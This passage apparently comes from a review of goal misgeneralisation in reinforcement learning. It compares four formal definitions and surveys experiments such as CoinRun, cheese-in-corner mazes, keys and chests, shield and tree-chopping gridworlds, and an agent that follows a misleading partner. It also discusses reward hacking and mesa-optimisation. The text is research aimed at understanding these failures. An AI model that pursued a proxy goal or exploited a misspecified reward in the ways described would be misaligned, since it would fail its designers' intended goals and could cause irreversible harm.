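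This reply works only if someone can specify a sensible list of goals and carry out the computation. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They add that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the division. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues, who devised the method in 2018, tested it only in small gridworlds. Langosco and colleagues proposed behavioural objectives for the agents they trained on CoinRun and other games by watching them play, and considered it enough that a plausible objective existed. Their formula defines the claim, but their evidence about trained agents comes from other experiments.

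### Retained capability

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. One of their examples is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight using a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice prefers cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights, so her weights are (−1, −5, −3). In both training examples, she picks a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop, some of which are cheaper or leave by day. Weights of (1, −5, 2) predict the same choices. An assistant that learns these weights will favour expensive flights and night flights when it can choose between non-stop flights.

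The definition rests on two concepts. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, makes it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the test setting, the model

1. is capable of what the intended goal requires,
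2. does not behave consistently with the intended goal, and
3. behaves consistently with some other goal.

The flight assistant meets all three conditions if tuning means changing its weights directly. With different weights it could book the cheapest flight, but it books expensive ones. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

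The first condition is the main difference between Shah and colleagues' definition and that of Langosco and colleagues. Suppose the test levels put the coin on a ledge that the agent can reach only by a kind of jump that never occurs in training. The agent runs past below and finishes the level. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the behaviour is goal-directed and the reward is low. Shah and colleagues count it as a capability failure if the jump would take long to learn, because the agent could not have collected the coin whatever its goal was.

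Shah and colleagues' definition of capability leaves open how much tuning counts as quick, and an agent may or may not qualify as capable depending on the answer. They call the definition provisional and hope others will improve on it. They also avoid assigning an agent one true goal. A model can be consistent with several goals in the same setting, and with different goals in training and at test.

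### Policies that agree in training and differ at test

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation by comparing policies directly. Let E be the training environments and E′ the test environments, and let π^R be a policy that maximises the expected reward under R. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is a reward function R′ such that

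π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R on E, and

π ≈ π^R′ on E′, where π^R′ and π^R differ.

In CoinRun, R is 1 when the player first gets the coin, and R′ is 1 when the player first reaches the right end of the level.

This version needs no prior and no concept of capability, and it explicitly requires a single R′ to explain the behaviour in both sets of levels. However, it is too permissive without a limit on R′, such as the list of goals in the gridworld test or a rule that R′ must be simple, because every policy maximises some reward function. For example, an agent might collect coins in training but jump on the spot whenever the coin is somewhere new. This is an obvious capability failure, but it is perfectly explained by a reward function that rewards collecting the coin when it is at the right-hand end and jumping on the spot in all other levels.

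The definition also has no condition on the test reward. An agent that runs to the end of the level and then comes back for the coin behaves differently from the best policy, so it counts as goal misgeneralisation. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the CoinRun experiments, a detour of 100 steps reduces its return by only about 10 per cent.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues start from the levels rather than the agent. They fix a true goal R and a proxy goal, which is a different reward function that favours much the same behaviour in training. They then ask what an agent can learn from each level about how the two goals differ.

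A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level cannot discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy goal optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. This shortfall is the policy's regret.

Suppose the true goal is "reach the coin" and the proxy is "reach cell 5". The corridor is non-distinguishing when the coin is in cell 5. When the coin is in cell 1, running right has a regret of 0.9, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9. If the coin were in cell 4 and vanished once collected, the level would still be non-distinguishing even though the coin has moved, because an agent heading for cell 5 would collect it on the first step.

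The full name of the second category is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". "Possibly" means that some policies pursuing the proxy goal fail at the true goal in such a level, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose a mouse must find cheese in an open room, the proxy goal is to go to the corner, and the cheese lies on one of several equally short routes there. Some mice that head for the corner will find the cheese and others will miss it. The level is distinguishing because at least one such policy misses the cheese, but training there corrects only the mice that take another route.

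A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change in how often C-distinguishing levels occur. These levels make up a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worry most about the case where α is near 0 and β is near 1. Unlike the definition by Armstrong and colleagues, this one explicitly allows rare evidence against the proxy goal in training.

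The shift makes goal misgeneralisation possible, but an agent may still learn the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the learning method's inductive bias. In theorems that require a criterion for misgeneralisation, they count an agent as having misgeneralised if its policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and its average regret there exceeds βC. They also assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

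### Where the definitions disagree

The table below applies the formal conditions literally, with "reach the end of the level" as the proxy goal in the last column. In these levels, the agent misses the coin if it simply runs to the end.

| Behaviour at test | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end, and quick tuning would make it fetch the coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
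| Runs to the end, and only long training would make it fetch the coin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jumps on the spot | No, with a prior like the gridworld's | No | Yes, unless R′ is restricted | No |
| Runs to the end, then returns for the coin | No | No | Yes | Only if βC is small |
| Image classifier uses the background instead of the object | Not covered | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

All four classify the standard CoinRun agent the same way, provided quick tuning would make it fetch coins. They differ mostly on agents whose skills are also incomplete and on how much reward an agent must lose to qualify.

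Langosco and colleagues require the test reward to be low without saying how low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out this gap in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They add that Shah and colleagues do not specify a reference value either, though Shah and colleagues show a random policy's score in two of their examples. The missing threshold matters in CoinRun because an agent can collect coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, only slightly more often than a policy of random moves to the right, which got it in 55.5 per cent.

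Regret gives a definite threshold, but Marklund and colleagues object that it measures the distance from the best possible result. An agent can fall well short of the best and still be useful. They propose two other reference values. The baseline value V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent at all, and anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a city-building game whose blocks are in random positions. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

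V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀,

where η runs from 0 to 1. In their gridworld example, people have already improved the situation and would go on doing so without the agent. The baseline value there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with a return of 3.9 has undone half of the benefit.

This scale is designed for a different purpose and cannot simply supply the missing threshold. CoinRun has no negative rewards, and no coins are collected if no agent plays, so the baseline is 0 and even an agent that misses every coin does no harm. Using this baseline as the threshold would exclude the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. For these games, it is more informative to compare an agent with the best policy and with one that ignores the coin. The baseline matters when an agent can make the situation worse.

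### Goals as an observer's description

All four definitions attribute goals based on behaviour. jbkjr and Langosco linked the behavioural objective to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system as if it had beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats such explanations as a perspective an observer can choose to take, not an inherent property of the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them inside a model.

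Shah and colleagues partly accept the view that goal misgeneralisation is a fact about the researcher's description and not about the agent. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to have any desire to pursue it. But an observer is not free to choose any description, because "reach the end of the level" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "reach the coin" does.

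However, different goals can sometimes predict an agent's behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour as well as heading for the right-hand end, and they needed further experiments to compare the two. An observer faces the same experimental ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The ambiguity does not undermine the claim that the agent is not pursuing the coin, but it limits what anyone can say about how the agent would behave in new kinds of level.

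### Capability failure

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability failure and goal misgeneralisation with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, in a world where a bot often showed the way. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties.

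Other cases are harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might run past a coin because it does not recognise it in an unfamiliar place. One could call this a failure of perception or a wrong goal, and Shah and colleagues' tuning condition would settle the question only if everyone agreed on how much tuning to allow. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real-world settings a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an overlap between the two kinds of failure in agents that propose and evaluate their own targets. Judging whether a target is worth pursuing involves knowing whether the agent can reach it, so better judgement of feasibility reduces both kinds of failure.

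A newsletter writer commenting on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

Separating the two is still useful in practice, because a remedy for capability failure can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that predicts reward. Improving the predictions of effects should make the agent more capable in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

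### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Reward misspecification means that the designer wrote the wrong reward function. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits that error, scoring highly on the written reward while doing badly by the designer's real standards. In goal misgeneralisation, the written reward can be correct, but the agent scores badly on it at test time.

In the corridor, suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the coin in cell 5 but writes a reward of 1 for every step right. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 then earns more than running right, and the agent never gets the coin. Under a 2024 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, a policy hacks a reward if it does better than some reference policy on the written reward but worse on the true one. Shuttling fits this definition, with running right as the reference policy.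 If the coin is instead moved to cell 1 and the agent still runs to cell 5, the problem is different, because the reward for reaching the coin was correct all along and the agent's failure gives a return of 0.

Shah and colleagues use three objectives to distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they write down, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. Reward misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

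The word "proxy" can be confusing because work on reward hacking usually uses it for the faulty reward that the agent trains on, while work on goal misgeneralisation uses "proxy goal" for a reward function that was not used in training. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can also occur together, since a designer who rarely sees distinguishing levels may get the reward wrong in exactly those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the reward is reliable.

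### Mesa-optimisation and inner misalignment

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation in 2019 for cases where a learned model itself searches, guided by an explicitly represented objective. Goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, as two agents in the corridor show. One is a table with the entry "right" for every cell. The other simulates the possible routes and picks the one that ends in cell 5. When the coin is in cell 1, both run to cell 5 and miss it, but only the agent that simulates routes is a mesa-optimiser.

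A mesa-optimiser can cause problems even when its objective is correct. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a prediction system that influences events to make its predictions come true. They therefore treat mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation as distinct, and they state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation, but this description fits only when the learned objective is wrong.

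"Inner misalignment" has a narrow and a broad meaning. In Hubinger's post, inner alignment concerns only mesa-optimisers and is one part of objective robustness, so the agent with the table cannot be inner misaligned in this sense. Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment" for any gap between the design objective and the revealed one, which makes it another name for goal misgeneralisation.

### Shortcut learning

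In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in training. For example, researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues regard this as goal misgeneralisation, with detecting snow as the unintended goal. Their definition allows this because it covers any learning system.

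Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about applying the term outside reinforcement learning. Within it, they roughly link capabilities to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. A classifier doesn't act in an environment, so it has no effects of actions to understand, and it is hard to tell whether it lacks a capability or has the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions. In the corridor, "always step right" is a shortcut policy and "reach cell 5" is a shortcut reward function, and both produce the same behaviour in ordinary play. With the trapdoor from the previous section, they lead agents to behave differently, provided the agent knows about it. An agent that always steps right still does so, while an agent that pursues cell 5 steps left into the trapdoor.

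## What agents do when the reward is moved

In the moved-coin experiment, the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues made the generator place it at random among the spots the player could reach. They excluded unreachable spots because an agent could fail to collect a coin there even if it was trying to.

The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It behaved the same way across several training runs with different random seeds.

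Moving the coin also creates a situation that never occurs in training, in which the agent reaches the right-hand end and the game continues. In the standard game, an agent that gets there touches the coin, which ends the episode. Armstrong and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it. In videos from Shah and colleagues, the agent dodges monsters on its way to the end, and the episode eventually times out with no reward. Their site has randomly selected videos as well as hand-picked ones, so viewers can check that the behaviour is typical.

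### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent as in the original experiment and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. The player crosses a CoinRun level from left to right, and a coin placed somewhere along the route is often in the way, so the agent may have got many of these coins without aiming for them.

Suppose that q is the share of levels in which the agent really goes for the coin, s is its success rate when it does, and b is the rate at which it hits the coin by accident when it doesn't. The overall success rate is then

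p = qs + (1 − q)b.

If p is 0.59 and s is 0.9, q is 0 when b is 0.59 but about 0.56 when b is 0.2. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of b, which researchers have obtained from three different baselines.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a policy that chooses at random between moving right, jumping to the right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. If both policies played 50,000 levels, the standard error of this difference is about 0.3 points, so luck in the choice of levels cannot explain it. With b = 0.555, the formula gives a q of about 8 per cent if an agent that goes for the coin always gets it (s = 1). If s is 0.717, the success rate of an agent the same team retrained to collect coins, q is about 22 per cent.

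These estimates count the whole difference as coin-seeking, which is probably wrong. The baseline policy moves in the same direction as the trained agent but lacks its skill. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent does better only because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins and touches more of them by accident. Skill could also reduce accidental contact, since an agent that clears obstacles with well-timed jumps may pass over a coin that a clumsier one would bump into. The accidental rate of a skilled agent could therefore be above or below 55.50 per cent. The team also watched the trained agent play and saw that it did not seek out the coin.

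As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would capture the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Such an agent can run and jump as well as any other but doesn't respond to the coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralisation than this baseline, meaning that it reached the end without the coin less often.

One explanation is that the coin attracted the agent slightly. Another is that the agent died or got stuck more often in the test levels. The researchers would not have counted those episodes as goal misgeneralisation, because they counted only episodes in which the agent missed the coin and still reached the end. They measured how often agents died or got stuck only on the kind of levels used in training, so these figures cannot show which explanation is right.

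This way of counting also helps explain why the two papers' figures look so different. A test episode can end with the agent getting the coin, reaching the end without it, or doing neither. Armstrong and colleagues report how often the agent gets the coin, and the other 40.87 per cent of their episodes include both deaths and runs to the end without it. Langosco and colleagues report only how often the agent runs to the end without the coin, so subtracting one paper's figure from 100 does not give the other's. Armstrong and colleagues note the discrepancy in a footnote, adding that one of the original researchers confirmed that the baselines differed and found the new scoring method reasonable.

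Shah and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing the same trained agent on levels with a visible coin and on levels with an invisible one. Any systematic difference in reward could come only from seeing the coin. The average rewards were nearly the same, so when the agent got the coin, it seems to have done so by accident.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
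|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Share of levels in which the agent gets the coin | Average reward, with 10 for the coin |
| Comparison | An agent that treats the coin as invisible | Random moves to the right | The same agent with an invisible coin |
| Result | Lower than the comparison | 59.13% against 55.50% | Nearly the same |
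| Other possible causes of a difference | Deaths or getting stuck at test | Better survival, different jumps | Chance |

Together, the three comparisons show that the coin could have a small effect on the agent's behaviour, but they rule it out as the agent's main goal. They do not establish what the agent is heading for instead, and distinguishing "move right" from "reach the wall" requires further tests.

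### The same result with another algorithm

Shah and colleagues changed the original agent by training it with V-MPO, another actor-critic method, and adding an LSTM, a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. They reserved almost 100 million levels for training, a thousand times as many as in the original experiment. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds, kept the version of each agent that had earned the most reward during training, and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

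Shah and colleagues' agent had memory, which rules out one explanation for the original agent's behaviour. The original agent's network received a single image at a time, so once a coin was out of view, nothing in its input could lead it back. Shah and colleagues' agent could in principle remember a coin it had passed, but it still typically ignored coins in the middle of the level and went to the end.

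Using more levels did not help, and neither did keeping the version with the most training reward. This is expected, because both goals earn the same reward in training.

PPO and V-MPO both train an actor and a critic on recent play, so the replication provides little evidence about agents that learn very differently, for example by planning with a learned model of the game. Nobody appears to have published a moved-coin replication with another algorithm or architecture in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiments use mazes, as Langosco and colleagues did in 2022.

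### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which the standard game places at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on an altered version where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested it on mazes with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Their CoinRun experiment did the reverse, training on the standard game and testing on an altered one.

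The agent's apparent goal also differs from the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues call the top right corner of the maze a location proxy and "move right" a directional proxy. In CoinRun, an agent can get a long way by moving in one direction and jumping when necessary. In a maze, the route to the top right corner may first lead down or to the left, and an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would soon be stuck in a dead end. The agent had to work out a route through a maze it had never seen to reach a corner that no longer held any reward.

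Cases where the agent gets the reward by accident are also easier to recognise in a maze. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the squares without creating loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. A mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese only if the cheese lies on that route or in a side passage that the mouse enters by mistake.

The agent preferred the corner more strongly than Langosco and colleagues had expected. It still used location as a proxy even when they varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training. A second maze experiment tested which of two visual features an agent prefers by making it choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape.

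Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the cheese experiment in 2025, moving the cheese's usual location to the top left corner. Their mazes are 15-by-15 grids, and the agent receives a set of yes-or-no entries for each square instead of a picture, which rules out artwork and backgrounds as causes of its behaviour. They again used PPO and a network similar to the one from 2022, so the experiment tests a new environment but not a new kind of learner. The agents learned to go to the corner when few or no training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

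The 2025 experiment scores agents better than the earlier one did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded the return for reaching the cheese and also the return the agent would have earned if the corner had been the true goal. In levels where the two goals conflict, the cheese return was low and the corner return was high. This combination is better evidence that the agents competently pursued the corner than a low cheese return alone, which an agent could also get by wandering. Some of the test mazes had no solution, so a perfect score was impossible. As a reference, the team used agents trained only on levels where the goals conflict.

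They also built a version of the maze that contains a dish. In ordinary training levels the cheese lies on the dish, but at test the two are in different places. Agents trained almost entirely on ordinary levels went to the dish at test, so a proxy goal can be an object as well as a fixed direction or location.

### Keys and chests

The proxy goal agreed perfectly with the true goal in the standard training levels of the coin and cheese experiments, but not in Langosco and colleagues' third game, Keys and Chests. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019 as a simple way to show an agent learning the wrong objective, and Langosco's team built it from the Procgen game Heist.

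The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it. If it walks over a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. In a training level with 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open 5 chests, and each key lets it earn one more reward. If a test level has 10 keys and 5 chests, the agent can still open only 5, so the last five keys are worthless and fetching them only delays the remaining rewards.

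During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game shows the keys in the inventory as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

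Fetching surplus keys loses much less reward than chasing the pictures. A detour of 100 steps to fetch the keys reduces the value of the last chest by only about 10 per cent, while an agent that chases the pictures until time runs out loses the value of every chest still closed. Langosco and colleagues found that reward was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. This comparison is imperfect because levels with few chests may be harder even for an agent that plays them well.

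Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version allows a fairer comparison. Their training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most 3 chests in either. They compared agents trained mostly on the first kind of level with agents trained only on the second, and found the same excessive key collecting.

### When the training data contradict the proxy

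The keys experiment is important because its training rewards distinguished collecting keys from opening chests. In standard CoinRun levels, by contrast, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" give a learner identical rewards. In the keys experiment, a reward for collecting keys would give 1 for picking up a key and 0 for opening a chest, whereas the true reward function does the opposite, so the two differ from the first key the agent picks up.

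Training ruled out the simplest version of the proxy, because an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would have earned nothing. But it did little to discourage the agent from valuing keys beyond their use for opening chests. As long as keys were scarce, an agent that overvalued them would still use them all, and would lose at most a little time by opening chests later than it could have. The resulting policy pursued the true goal of opening chests but also put too much weight on collecting keys, which Langosco and colleagues call an instrumental goal.

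Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur even when only the intended reward function fits the training data perfectly. A designer cannot rule out a proxy goal just by showing that the training levels contradict it, because the agent's behaviour also depends on how much reward it loses in training by pursuing that goal.

A critic could argue that the agent instead learned a routine, keys first and chests afterwards, and has no goal that involves keys. Both explanations predict much the same play in these levels. They also both fit the episodes in which the agent chased pictures of keys, since an agent following the routine would go after anything that looked like an uncollected key.

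### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built a gridworld with a similar problem. Five monsters chase the agent around a 14-by-14 grid that also contains apples and shields. An apple gives a reward of 1 and a collision with a monster gives −1. If the agent has a shield, a collision destroys both the monster and the shield and carries no penalty. The agent can carry up to 10 shields. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

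The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are almost always useful then. Later, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and played almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

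Insufficient training is an unlikely explanation. For each episode length, the team trained 10 agents for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had stopped improving. The team left out the best and worst agents and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

As with the keys, the training data contained evidence against the proxy, because the agent got a reward for each apple it ate and never for a shield. The 25-step agent did not prefer shields as strongly as it could have. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between collecting shields only when monsters are present and always preferring shields to apples.

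Unlike the other experiments, this one only made the episode longer. Nobody moved the reward or changed how the game generates its levels. By destroying monsters, the agent itself created the situation in which its behaviour was wrong.

### An agent that cuts down all the trees

Shah and colleagues' second gridworld has no separate test at all. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, in a world of 10 by 10 squares that starts with 10 trees and never resets. When there are n trees and n is less than 10, a new one appears with probability

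r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n)/log(1 + 10)).

With r_max at 0.3 and r_min at one in a million, this probability is about 0.29 when nine trees are left, 0.09 when one is left, and one in a million when none are left. The best policy is to chop more slowly when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. Chopping faster always earned more reward at this stage, so the agent's experience didn't distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. As the agent became more skilful, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 parallel copies of the world, and then received almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to chop hardly faster than a random policy when there were six trees or fewer, and much faster when there were seven or more. The worlds then usually had between six and nine trees. In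 other runs, with r_min set to zero, the agent destroyed the forest permanently.

This is a weaker example of goal misgeneralisation than the others. The agent was still learning and had arguably not yet found out what happens when the trees are gone. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a small amount of tuning would make the agent do what the designer intended, yet this agent took a long time to recover. In the example's favour, the delay was partly due to the empty worlds, which gave the agent almost nothing to learn from, and chopping more slowly required no new skill. The experiment does show that an agent can make its mistake irreversible before it has had a chance to learn from it.

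### Following a partner in the wrong order

The agent described earlier that followed a misleading bot around coloured spheres is called MEDAL-ADR. Another team trained it in 2022 to learn from other agents in its world, not to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. Its task was to visit the spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It got a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one.

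In training, the world sometimes contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and continue alone, so it did not have to discover the order by trial and error. As long as every bot was an expert, the goals "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "do what the bot does" led to the same behaviour whenever a bot was present.

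Shah and colleagues then kept the partner in the world for the whole episode and varied its policy. They used worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, and ran each type of partner with 100 random seeds. When the partner always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent's reward ended up far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have finished with 0 or 1.

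This case is more serious than the coin or the cheese because the result is negative. Measured against the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues, an agent that misses every coin does no harm, but the agent that follows the wrong partner does, since it incurs penalties that would not otherwise have occurred.

The agent could observe its penalties, but it may not have learned to respond to them by abandoning its partner and exploring. Its partners in training were reliable, so it would rarely have been penalised for following one closely.

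The reward in training depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, not on its distance from the partner. An auxiliary task also trained the network to predict the partner's relative position. This task did not reward following, but it may have made following easier to learn because the network had to keep track of the partner. Without the auxiliary task, the agent might follow its partner less faithfully.

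### Constructed and accidental cases

Researchers constructed most of these cases deliberately. Langosco and colleagues changed the maze so that the cheese was always in the corner, and chose the proportions of keys and chests to produce a conflict at test. Shah and colleagues designed both of their gridworlds to demonstrate misgeneralisation. The only reinforcement learning agent they describe as a case found "in the wild" is the one that follows its partner.

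CoinRun lies somewhere in between. Langosco and colleagues constructed the test, but the ambiguity was already in the game Cobbe and colleagues had designed. The partner-following agent came from an ordinary research project, but only a deliberately misleading bot exposed the problem. In both cases, researchers with other aims created a training environment that fitted more than one goal, and the ambiguity caused no visible problems until someone tested for it.

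Constructed cases can prove that goal misgeneralisation can occur, and they let researchers vary one feature at a time. They are poor evidence of how often it occurs, as acknowledged by Shah and colleagues, who suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they change at test. Researchers would have to choose those features without knowing which ones matter, and report every change they tested, including those that made no difference.

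Nobody has yet made such an estimate for the Procgen games. In the largest recent study of a related question, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over 100 maze agents with PPO and tested them on pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Their work can show which objects such agents prefer, but every agent learned in a small maze that the researchers had designed to study goals.

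## Finding out which goal an agent is pursuing

The moved-coin test shows that the CoinRun agent is not pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. The agent could be moving right, heading for the end of the level, or heading for the tall wall that stands there. With any of these goals, it would go past a coin in the middle of the level and up to the wall. Distinguishing between them requires a level in which they lead to different behaviour.

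Langosco and colleagues built such a level by letting the player walk through the wall. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or come back if it slips through, while an agent that moves right should keep going. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued right. An agent that turned back 3 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of never doing so in 114 encounters.

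The agent went through the wall and never came back, and the second fact is more informative. The agent had met only solid walls in training, so if it had been heading for the wall, it might have pushed against it and fallen through by accident. But it would then have been on the wrong side and should have returned.

| Possible goal | Coin in the middle of the level | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
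| Get the coin | Stops to get the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| Stay at the wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Touch the wall once | Runs past the coin | No prediction after the first touch |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs past the coin | Keeps going right |
| Always move right | Runs past the coin | Keeps going right |

Of the goals that fit the moved-coin test, the permeable-wall test rules out only staying at the wall. The agent's goal may still be to touch the wall once, because training episodes ended when it reached the coin beside the wall, so it never had a reason to learn to stay there. The test doesn't separate the last two goals either. Separating them would require a level whose route doubles back to the left, and an agent that has never seen such a route might fail there for lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues adopt "move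 right", the simplest description that fits both tests.

### The actor and the critic disagree

The critic estimates future return during training, so it seems an obvious place to look for an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its average estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

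A critic that ignored the coin could predict the reward on the training levels as well as one that used it, which explains this result.

In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate is highest when the agent is just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally lies. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues show, the estimate peaks around step 35. The agent then walks away from that spot, through the wall. Someone who looked only at the critic's estimates would conclude that the agent's goal is to be at the wall, and would predict its behaviour wrongly in all 114 cases.

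The disagreement is possible because the critic influences the actor only through updates during training. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 beside the wall and 6 beyond it. The error for the step through the wall is then 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, and an update would make that step less likely. But the training levels had solid walls and the episodes ended at the coin, so the actor never received this correction. On those levels it could learn to move right without learning where the critic's estimates are highest.

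Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attribute the disagreement between the actor and the critic, which share most of one network, to different inductive biases. It could also arise because the critic predicts future reward while the actor chooses actions, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one, so a correct critic would not prove that an agent is safe to use.

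### Choices between candidate goals

A more general behavioural test is to put two candidate goals in the same level and record which one the agent chooses. In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line to get there. An agent indifferent between colour and shape would have chosen the gem about half the time.

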